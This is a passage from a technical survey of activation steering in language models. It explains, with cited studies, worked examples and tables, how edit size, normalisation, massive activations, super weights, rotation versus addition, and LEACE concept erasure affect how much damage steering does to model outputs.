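Here $F$ stands for the remaining layers. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again. The difference in score between the two prompts' most likely next tokens followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, sets of activations that lead to nearly the same output.

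To see where these regions come from, they repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. In untrained models the median curve was close to a straight line. It became steeper with training and model size, though OLMo-1B's curve stopped changing earlier than OLMo-7B's. The maximum slope of the individual curves, which doesn't depend on where the jumps are, also increased. So the median curve didn't steepen only because the jumps for different pairs moved to the same value of $\alpha$.

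Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. When they made the replacement after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump. In all of these experiments, $B$ came from a real prompt, so crossing the boundary replaced one sensible prediction with another. The experiments did not test activations that no prompt would produce, which steering can create.

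A later test by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find flat regions in a Gemma model. They rotated early activations without changing their length, and small rotations had little effect on any of their six models, including Gemma-2-9B. Adding a vector at right angles to an activation, with relative edit size $r$, rotates the activation by $\arctan r$, so a size of 0.2 corresponds to about 11 degrees. In one Gemma-2-9B example, rotating 20 degrees toward a "female" direction ($r = 0.36$) or 30 degrees toward a "poverty" direction ($r = 0.58$) was enough to change the topic of a completion.

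Small edits have little effect in part because later layers undo some of the change. *Detecting the Disturbance (2025)* tracked an injected vector through the layers after the injection. The cosine between the edited and original streams returned toward 1, and the edit's component along the injected direction shrank roughly exponentially. The shrinking component is stronger evidence that later layers undo the edit, because the cosine would also rise if they added a lot to both streams.

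It is less clear why models do this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour error correction as the explanation, in which the network suppresses interference between the many concepts that share its activation space. They also consider that training may have made the network generally robust, or that the network may move unusual activations back toward the set of ordinary ones.

### How normalisation treats a large edit

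Before each attention or MLP component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a fixed length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the version that Llama and many other models use, leaving out a learned scale:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The normalised vector always has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. A longer steering vector therefore takes up more of the normalised vector without making it longer.

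Adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to an activation of length 10 gives a sum of length $\sqrt{100 + 4} \approx 10.2$. After normalisation, the component along the original direction is $10/10.2$, or 98%, of the vector's length. If the added vector has length 40, the sum has length 41.2 and this fraction is only 24%. In general, the fraction is $1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$, where $r$ is the relative edit size, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. For small $r$ the fraction falls by about $r^2/2$, so an edit of relative size 0.2 reduces it by only 2%.

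This fraction changes smoothly, so normalisation alone doesn't create a sharp boundary, but it does explain how a large edit can almost remove the prompt from the computation. Later layers can't offset such an edit, because each receives an input of fixed length and so can add only a limited amount to the stream, while the steering vector can be any length.

### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, ICML 2026) works out what happens between these extremes. It starts with a model simple enough to solve exactly, with no attention, MLPs or normalisation. Each context has a vector $h$, and a single matrix turns that vector into scores for the next token. Every token belongs to exactly one concept, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept. The paper also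 assumes that training was perfect, so the model's probabilities match those in the data.

The steering vector is the average $h$ for contexts with the target concept minus the average for contexts without it. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ in the first group minus its average in the second. It follows from these definitions that steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of $z$ from $p(z)$ to

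$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

As steering gets stronger, a token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of the current prediction. But stronger steering raises that average by moving probability to tokens with high $M$. Most tokens therefore become more likely until the average passes their $M$, then less likely. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely, and those with the lowest $M$ become less likely from the start. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it.

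For example, suppose that steering toward joy involves just three tokens:

| Strength $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" ($M = 2$) | "happy" ($M = 1$) | "fine" ($M = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 2% | 0.05% |

"Happy" fits the target concept, but its probability peaks at about 32% and then falls almost to zero. The table also shows how smooth changes in probability can cause a sudden change in output. A program that always picks the most likely token switches from "fine" to "ecstatic" at a strength of about 2.25, even though no probability jumps there.

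Their theorem about cross-entropy, the usual training loss, describes the overall cost. For small $\alpha$, the loss increases by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 \sum_j \pi_j \,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and the variance is over the tokens the model predicts there. Since this model matches the data exactly, the increase in loss equals the average KL divergence from the original prediction, so the theorem is the quadratic cost formula applied to this model. In the joy example, the variance is 0.118. At strength 0.5 the formula gives 0.015 nats and the exact figure is 0.018. At strength 4 it gives 0.94, while the exact figure is 3.13.

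Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the model is perfectly trained, so its loss is already as low as possible before steering. In an imperfectly trained model, a small edit in the right direction could lower the loss.

For very strong steering they return to real transformers. As $\alpha$ grows, the normalised final vector approaches the normalised steering vector, and the scores approach

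$$\mathrm{LN}(v)\,W^\top$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation and $W$ is the unembedding matrix. The prompt no longer appears in this expression, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the prompt was. It also means that the loss must level off, because making the vector still longer changes almost nothing.

They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a few million to several billion parameters, with twelve concepts such as evil, joy and coding. In every model, loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero strength, rose on both sides and levelled off at large strengths. The probabilities of most tokens they plotted rose and fell as predicted. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for "evil" included "horrifying" and "murderous", and those for "medical" included "cardiovascular". To measure how often a concept appeared in whole answers, they sampled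 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had another language model judge them. The frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some exceptions, the most likely token became a dash or a full stop, and the text degenerated.

The simplified model predicted the shape of the response better than it predicted which tokens would dominate under strong steering. The dominant tokens matched the extreme values of $M$ when the edit was at the final layer, but generally not when it was at a middle layer, where most steering takes place.

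### The activation-manifold account

Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the same kind of curve. They assume that the activations a model handles well lie near a low-dimensional set, or manifold, and that later layers interpret an activation less reliably the further it is from that set. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves the manifold. They represent the remaining reliability at strength $m$ by

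$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $m_0$ is a point at which the line meets the manifold, and $L$ and $p$ control how quickly reliability falls. Positive and negative strengths have their own values of all three. The model's general competence then depends on $D(m)$ alone. Its preference for the target concept depends on $D(m)$ multiplied by a straight line in $m$, so it first grows steadily and then flattens or collapses.

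These are all assumptions. Xu and colleagues measured only the probabilities of prewritten answers in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Each question had one answer expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. The log of the ratio of their probabilities measured preference, and their combined probability measured competence. Xu and colleagues then fitted the two formulas to the results, and the curves explained between 83% and 99% of the variance, usually more than 95%.

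The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. $D(m)$ has six adjustable numbers and each formula adds two or three more, so the formulas would closely fit many smooth curves with one hump, whatever caused them. Xu and colleagues never measured how far any activation was from the manifold. The formula is also somewhat at odds with the assumption behind it. Reliability is supposed to fall steadily as the edit grows, but the formula puts its highest value at $m_0$, which need not be zero. Because competence means the probability of two particular answers, a model that switched to a different but equally sensible answer would also appear less competent.

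The explanation led to a training method, SPLIT, which widens the gap between the two answers while keeping both likely. SPLIT scored higher than the alternatives in most comparisons. But its loss function has no term for distance from the manifold, so its success doesn't show that the explanation is right.

The two theories agree that the effects eventually level off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this from normalisation, a known part of the model, while Xu and colleagues build it into $D(m)$. The theories differ more on where damage starts. In the simplified steering model, any shift in the prediction does damage, even when the activation is ordinary. In the manifold account, damage comes mainly from activations unlike any the model normally produces.

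The experiments on stable regions suggest that we should distinguish changed predictions from nonsensical ones. Replacing $A$ with $B$ leads to a very different prediction, but $B$ is an ordinary activation and the prediction makes sense for the prompt that produced $B$. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't require leaving the manifold. We don't yet know whether collapse into nonsense does. A direct test would compare edits with equal KL divergence that end at different distances from ordinary activations.

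### Massive activations

Some damage depends on a few numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They count a value as massive if it is over 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has up to four at a time, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

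When Sun, Chen and colleagues set these four values to zero in one layer, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37% and its perplexity became infinite. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Setting four values of ordinary size to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive values with their averages over many texts also had no effect, so the model depends on them being present but doesn't use them to store anything about the particular text.

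Normalisation helps to explain why damage can appear suddenly. The two largest values in LLaMA2-7B average 2,557 and −1,507, which together make a vector of length 2,968. Suppose the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.5. Their combined length is then 32, about 1% of the total, so they contribute little to the normalised vector. An edit that shifts the two large values by a few units barely changes that vector, but setting them to zero turns it by nearly 90 degrees and makes the remaining coordinates about 93 times as large after normalisation.

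Such a change spreads because later tokens attend heavily to the tokens with massive values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these values in Llama 2 7B to an early MLP, which squares its input's component along one direction and multiplies the square by a very large factor. The result stays in the residual stream until a late layer adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

But the collapse doesn't happen in every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of them.

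| Model | Original | Massive values set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which models would collapse. Models whose massive activations appear abruptly in early layers, stay constant and vanish abruptly near the end tend to be more vulnerable, but Gemma-7B collapses without following this pattern. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. Developers may be able to prevent them, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing how the network normalises its activations during training, without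 making language modelling worse.

Massive activations may also help models tolerate small changes. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) considers networks whose units switch on or off at a threshold. It proves that, under certain conditions, a large enough value in the input keeps every unit far from its threshold, so a small change can't switch any of them. In Pythia 1.4B, massive activations grew during training at about the same time as the model became more resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes to its token embeddings.

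They also removed massive activations from trained models. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest values to zero reduced the share of predictions that survived such an attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random values reduced it only to 57%. But zeroing the largest values also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, and a badly damaged model's predictions may change easily for other reasons.

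This only partly explains stable regions. The theorem leaves out attention and normalisation, and the regions it describes seem to be much smaller than stable regions. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of units switched sign between two prompts, but the output usually jumped only once.

### Super weights

A single weight can be just as important. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in the second MLP matrix of an early layer of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy fell from 70% to 35%. Removing 7,000 other large weights lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the models they examined had no more than three of these super weights, and none had more than six.

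The super weight helps produce a massive activation. Removing the weight made that activation 75% smaller. Restoring the activation alone recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways. Without the weight, the model gave much more probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

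Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had listed. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Removing the largest weights from five other models had no effect, which mainly shows that size is a poor way to find super weights. Subramanian and colleagues take it as evidence that super weights aren't universal, but they didn't search those five models for sudden spikes in activations, which is how Yu and colleagues had found theirs.

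Multiple-choice tests can also make this kind of collapse look mild. In OLMo-7B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on one such test of science questions fell only from 73% to 61%. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to four fixed answers and picks the highest, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

Changing the wrong weights can do as much harm as removing them. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights in OLMo-1B, and its accuracy on the same questions fell from 61% to 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once. Low-rank training, which adjusts whole matrices in a coordinated way, also raised accuracy and changed the size of the super weights by an average of only 0.03%. As with activation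 edits, a limit on the size of the change could therefore rule out a helpful edit while allowing a harmful one.

Other kinds of model have similar weak points. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked words over several rounds. Removing one activation coordinate lowered the model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 83% to zero, and the model answered a question about buying glasses by repeating the word "buy". Removing the largest coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points. This result may differ from the collapse of other Llama models because Conzelmann and colleagues chose the coordinate by its average size over all tokens, which could miss one that is massive at only a few. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a related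 pattern in models that send each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts, where a very small number of the experts are crucial.

### When damage is gradual

An edit can also do harm without crossing a boundary or disturbing any critical number. When Janiak and colleagues moved between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" in Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$. They think such similar prompts lie within the same stable region, where small shifts have small effects.

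Small effects can add up over a long answer. Suppose a solution contains 20 critical tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99. It then gets all 20 right 82% of the time. If an edit lowers each probability to 0.97, the KL divergence is only about 0.009 nats per token, but the success rate falls to 54%. This loss appears only when the model samples its answers, not when it always picks the most likely token, because the correct token is still by far the most likely at every step.

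A single token can also turn a small shift into an obvious failure. *FOCUS & RePAIR (2026)* studied models with weights removed to save memory and found that repetitive loops tend to start abruptly. Replacing a few likely tokens at the start of a loop often prevented it. Near that point, a slight change in probabilities can determine whether the rest of the answer makes sense.

Averages can also make sudden damage look gradual. The smooth loss curves in the steering-strength experiments average a million predictions. If each prediction jumped at a different strength, the average would still rise smoothly. Telling many small shifts from a few large ones would require a record of individual predictions.

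## Limiting how far an activation moves

The easiest way to keep steering close to the original computation is to limit how far it moves an activation. This limit doesn't account for the direction of the move, but applying it requires only measuring the typical norm of activations.

### Relative edit size

Steering strengths can be compared between layers only as relative edit sizes, because activation lengths can change quickly with depth. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a typical activation length of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 30 therefore has a relative edit size of 0.4 at layer 22 but 0.16 at layer 24. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that activations also tend to be longer in larger models.

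In Raj's experiments, relative edit size had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in loss on Wikipedia text. But edit size is a poor predictor of how much the target behaviour changes. The chosen steering vectors shifted the target behaviours by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Raj divides by the average length of the activations at a layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each step by the length of the activation it changes. The two definitions differ when activation lengths vary a lot between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation three quarters of the way through seven models in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the length was 12.5% of the mean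 for generated tokens but 140% for all prompt tokens, largely because the first few positions have unusual lengths. An average that includes those positions can therefore be a bad estimate of the activation length at an ordinary token.

### Addition and rotation

Let $s$ be a steering direction of length 1, $L$ the length of the activation $h$, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. Adding $\alpha s$ changes both the angle and the length. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, give the new length, from which the new cosine follows:

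$$\|h + \alpha s\| = \sqrt{L^2 + 2\alpha c L + \alpha^2}, \qquad c_{\text{new}} = \frac{cL + \alpha}{\|h + \alpha s\|}$$

Suppose an activation has length 10 and cosine 0.1, and the aim is a cosine of 0.5. The activation has a component of 1 along $s$ and a component of 9.95 at right angles to it. Addition changes only the first. Aparin and Gaintseva derive the step needed to reach a target cosine $\gamma$:

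$$\alpha = L\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1 - c^2}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

Here the step is about 4.74. The new components are 5.74 and 9.95, and the new length is 11.49.

Renormalised addition takes the same step and then shrinks the result back to its original length:

$$h' = L\,\frac{h + \alpha s}{\|h + \alpha s\|}$$

Rotation toward a target angle goes there directly. If $v$ is the unit vector along the part of $h$ at right angles to $s$, the new activation is

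$$h' = L\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\; v\right)$$

In the example, this gives components of 5 along $s$ and 8.66 at right angles to it, a length of 10 and a movement of about 4.20. Rotation shrinks the right-angle component by 13%, whereas addition does not change it. That component contains everything about the activation except its component along $s$.

Rotation moves the activation less than addition does, but an even shorter step can reach a cosine of 0.5. The shortest such step has length 4.11 and reduces the activation's length to 9.12, so preserving length is a different constraint from moving the activation as little as possible.

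These methods also differ in how they treat other tokens. Suppose a second activation has length 10 and cosine −0.3. The table shows where it ends up under the six methods that Aparin and Gaintseva compare, when each method is set to bring the first activation to a cosine of 0.5.

| Method | First activation: cosine, length | Second activation: cosine, length |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of a fixed vector | 0.50, 11.49 | 0.18, 9.70 |
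| Renormalised addition of a fixed vector | 0.50, 10 | 0.18, 10 |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | 0.50, 10 | 0.12, 10 |
| Matched addition (step chosen for each token) | 0.50, 11.49 | 0.50, 11.02 |
| Rotation to a target angle | 0.50, 10 | 0.50, 10 |
| The same rotation, then 20% longer | 0.50, 12 | 0.50, 12 |

Adding a fixed vector can move one token's activation all the way to the target but leave another's well short of it. It can also shorten or lengthen an activation.

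Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations in a different way. They choose one plane in advance, containing the steering direction $b_1$ and a second direction $b_2$ that captures how the steering direction varies between layers. If $Ph$ is the part of the activation in that plane, the edit is

$$h' = h - Ph + \|Ph\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

The edit leaves everything outside the plane unchanged, which limits how far it can move the activation. If the first activation from the example has components 1 and 2 in the plane, then $\|Ph\|$ is about 2.24. No angle $\theta$ can move the activation by more than 4.47 or raise its cosine with $b_1$ above 0.224, so the edit cannot reach the target of 0.5. Vu and Nguyen compensate for this by editing the input to every attention and MLP component.

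### The case for keeping the length

The main argument for rotation is that normalisation makes attention and MLP components respond only to an activation's direction. You et al. also found that true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, gave activations of almost the same average length. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages differed by less than 1% at every layer. If length carries no information about the concept, there seems to be no reason for an edit to change it.

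However, normalisation also weakens the case against changing an activation's length. A longer activation can matter only because later layers' additions change its direction less. Multiplying an edited activation by $\beta$ has the same effect on the final prediction as dividing everything that later layers add at that position by $\beta$. Whether that is harmful depends on whether those additions are useful.

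The experimental case is stronger. You et al. rotated activations part of the way toward a "truthful" direction, by an amount that depended on how far they leaned the other way. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rotation raised accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA from 34% to 50%, while Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) reached 36%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 60.6% to 62.1% with rotation and was 60.7% with CAA. They also scored written answers by multiplying the percentage that were truthful by the percentage that were informative. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rotation raised this score from 74% to 78%, while CAA lowered it to 68%.

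These comparisons don't isolate length, because the additive method applied the same push to every token. You et al. therefore also compared the two methods without the adaptive strength. They increased the strength of each and tracked the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions the activations spread over. Where both methods had reduced the effective rank by about 50, rotation's multiple-choice accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher. This is good evidence that rotation achieves higher accuracy for a given loss of variety in the activations, though a lower rank doesn't itself measure damage to the model's output.

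*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) similarly reports that rotation steered models away from harmful answers more effectively than a matched additive update. Both left activations for harmless prompts mostly in place.

But preserving length doesn't make an edit safe. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, You and colleagues increased the strength of the rotation at a single layer:

| Strength | Multiple-choice accuracy | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
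|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.4 | 32.4% | 48.8% | 96.5% |
| 0.6 | 37.1% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 93.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% |

At full strength, nearly every answer was truthful, but most gave no useful information. The multiple-choice score improved throughout, so someone who looked only at that score would have chosen the most damaging setting. The activations had their original length in every row.

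Vu and Nguyen tested their rotation method at 10-degree steps around a full circle, using models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six benchmarks of 100 questions each. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the unsteered model, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did worse on all six benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. These tests used a version that rotates only activations that already pointed partly toward the steering direction, so accuracy may have stayed close partly because many activations were never edited. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, the 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, while the larger models remained coherent.

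### Testing angle and length separately

Aparin and Gaintseva designed their study to separate the two effects. They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and the sentiment of short and long reviews. For each model and dataset, the steering direction was the difference between the average activations for 256 positive and 256 negative examples. They steered every token at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model, toward cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Methods without a target for each token had to reach the same cosine on average. They measured collateral damage by perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

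They first tested whether the concepts are encoded in an activation's direction or its length. For each concept, they trained three linear classifiers: one on the original activations, one on activations rescaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. On short reviews in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these were right 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% of the time. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by less than one point, while length alone gave 45 to 58%, close to guessing. This held even for Gemma-2-9B, where lengths vary much more from prompt to prompt. The results support the premise of the rotation methods, at least for these concepts.

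Preserving an activation's length doesn't necessarily make an edit better. Matched addition and rotation to a target angle give an activation the same direction, but only rotation preserves its length. If the activation starts at right angles to the steering direction, matched addition increases its length by 5% at a target cosine of 0.3 and by 40% at 0.7. The two methods did about equally well at low target cosines, but at high ones rotation raised perplexity much more and lowered MMLU accuracy further.

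To test the effect of length directly, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a target angle and multiplied the result by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The next table gives the average perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The last column gives the average improvement on the steering task when the length was unchanged (a factor of 1).

| Target cosine | 10% shorter | Same length | 10% longer | 20% longer | Task improvement |
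|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 points |

At a target of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. Task performance changed by at most 2.5 points across the four lengths. Strictly preserving the activation's length is therefore the wrong rule for very strong edits.

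The practical benefit is smaller than that factor suggests, because a model is useless at either 84 or 152 times its normal perplexity. The choice of angle matters far more than the choice of length. Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 improves the task score by less than one point but more than quadruples perplexity, so there is little reason to go beyond 0.3. At 0.3, the extra length lowers perplexity by only about 1%, and at 0.1 it raises perplexity slightly.

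Like matched addition and target rotation, fixed addition and its renormalised version produce activations that differ only in length, but their perplexities stayed close as the target rose. This complicates the conclusion that extra length helps. Rotation by a fixed angle also preserves length, yet it did much worse than renormalised addition at high targets, so how the edit is spread over tokens must matter too.

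The first token may explain part of this. In Llama and Qwen models, its activation is much longer than other tokens' activations, and some models collapse without its massive values. Adding a vector of length 4.74 to an activation of length 1,000 turns it by only about 0.3 degrees. A rotation method turns a long activation just as it would a short one, and target rotation also shrinks the component perpendicular to the steering direction. Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to repeat their comparison without steering the first token.

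They suggest instead that length sets how much information an activation can hold, so a strongly steered activation of the original length can't hold enough of the context. Normalisation suggests another explanation, because it gives the next component the same input whether or not the activation is 20% longer. The extra length only reduces the relative weight of what later layers add, by 17%. If those layers respond badly to a distorted input, weakening their response could lower perplexity without giving the activation any more capacity.

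Fixing both angle and length still leaves many possible edits. Aparin and Gaintseva kept both constant and turned the rest of the activation by 0.1 or 0.2 radians, which raised perplexity by about 5% and 22% respectively. Turning it toward directions in which activations vary a lot did more harm than turning it toward random ones. This fits the earlier evidence that the output is most sensitive to those high-variance directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports that results vary between inputs even when the steering directions are well aligned. Its experiments cover 100 concepts, and it attributes the variation to properties of the activation space that can't be identified from the usual difference vectors.

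### The smallest change that erases a concept

The methods so far start with a type of edit and then limit its strength. Another approach is to state what the edit must achieve and find the smallest change that achieves it. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, takes this approach to removing a concept from activations.

Let $X$ be an activation and $Z$ a label, such as whether the token is a noun. The aim is to change $X$ so that no linear classifier can predict $Z$ with a lower loss than one that ignores $X$. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every label, or equivalently, when every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with every label.

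A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activation. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing the individual scores in a group with their average can't raise the average loss. If all the groups have the same average activation, a linear classifier therefore does at least as well by giving every activation the same score. If the averages differ, a linear classifier can use the difference to lower its cross-entropy.

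"No linear classifier" has a narrow meaning here. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when two groups have equal averages. Suppose one group's scores are −1, −1 and 2, and the other's are 0, 0 and 0. Both averages are 0, but a cutoff at −0.5 classifies five of the six cases correctly. Nonlinear classifiers may also recover information that a linear one can't.

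Many maps make the averages equal. *LEACE* looks for the one with the smallest mean squared change among affine maps, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant. Its solution is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. $P$ then picks out the part correlated with the label, $W^{+}$ returns it to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it.

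For a label with two values, the formula becomes simpler. If $d$ is the difference between the two group averages and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations is invertible, then

$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d$$

The edit always moves the activation along $d$, but the distance depends on how the coordinates vary together.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Only the first coordinate's mean differs between the groups, so $d$ points along that coordinate. Plain projection, which removes the whole component along $d$, sets the first coordinate to 0. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear guess of the first coordinate from the second without using the label. The activation $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$ under projection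 and $(0.8, 1)$ under LEACE. Both maps erase the concept in the linear sense, but the mean squared change is 1 for projection and 0.36 for LEACE.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent when the activations have zero mean and are whitened. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so removing a steering direction by plain projection usually changes them more than necessary.

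The same LEACE map minimises the average squared distance between the old and new activations under every fixed weighting of directions. COAST and FishBack weight directions with their matrices $\Sigma$ and $G$. One map can be minimal for every fixed weighting because LEACE's condition applies to each coordinate of the new activation separately, so reducing the change in one coordinate never requires a larger change in another.

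### Why the smallest change can still do harm

Small erasures can be fairly harmless. *LEACE* removed gender from the final-layer activations of BERT, an early language model, for a set of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from these activations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. To erase parts of speech from BERT's activations, LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions, while an older method that removes directions one after another took out 360 and still left some linear information.

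Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer had a much larger effect. The layers had to be edited in order, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers produce. The next table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The control removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, without using the context.

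| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |

After the erasure, Pythia-6.9B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. SAL, an earlier erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, produced even higher losses of 3.24 on LLaMA-7B and 4.17 on Pythia-6.9B. Making a smaller change helped, but it did not keep the models' outputs close to the originals.

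Part of this extra loss is probably the intended effect, since a model needs part-of-speech information to write grammatical text. *LEACE* presents the result as evidence of how heavily models rely on that information. The experiment can't separate the loss caused by removing it from the loss caused by other damage, because no one knows how well a model could predict text without it.

The mathematics doesn't rule out either kind of harm. The smallest change that meets a demanding condition may still be large, and an average can hide big changes to a few important activations. The guarantee for every fixed weighting doesn't extend to KL divergence, because the curvature matrix $G$ varies between activations, so no single weighting represents it, and because the quadratic formula fails for large changes. LEACE also applies the same map to every input, including text where the concept needed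 no edit.

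## Leaving unrelated inputs unchanged

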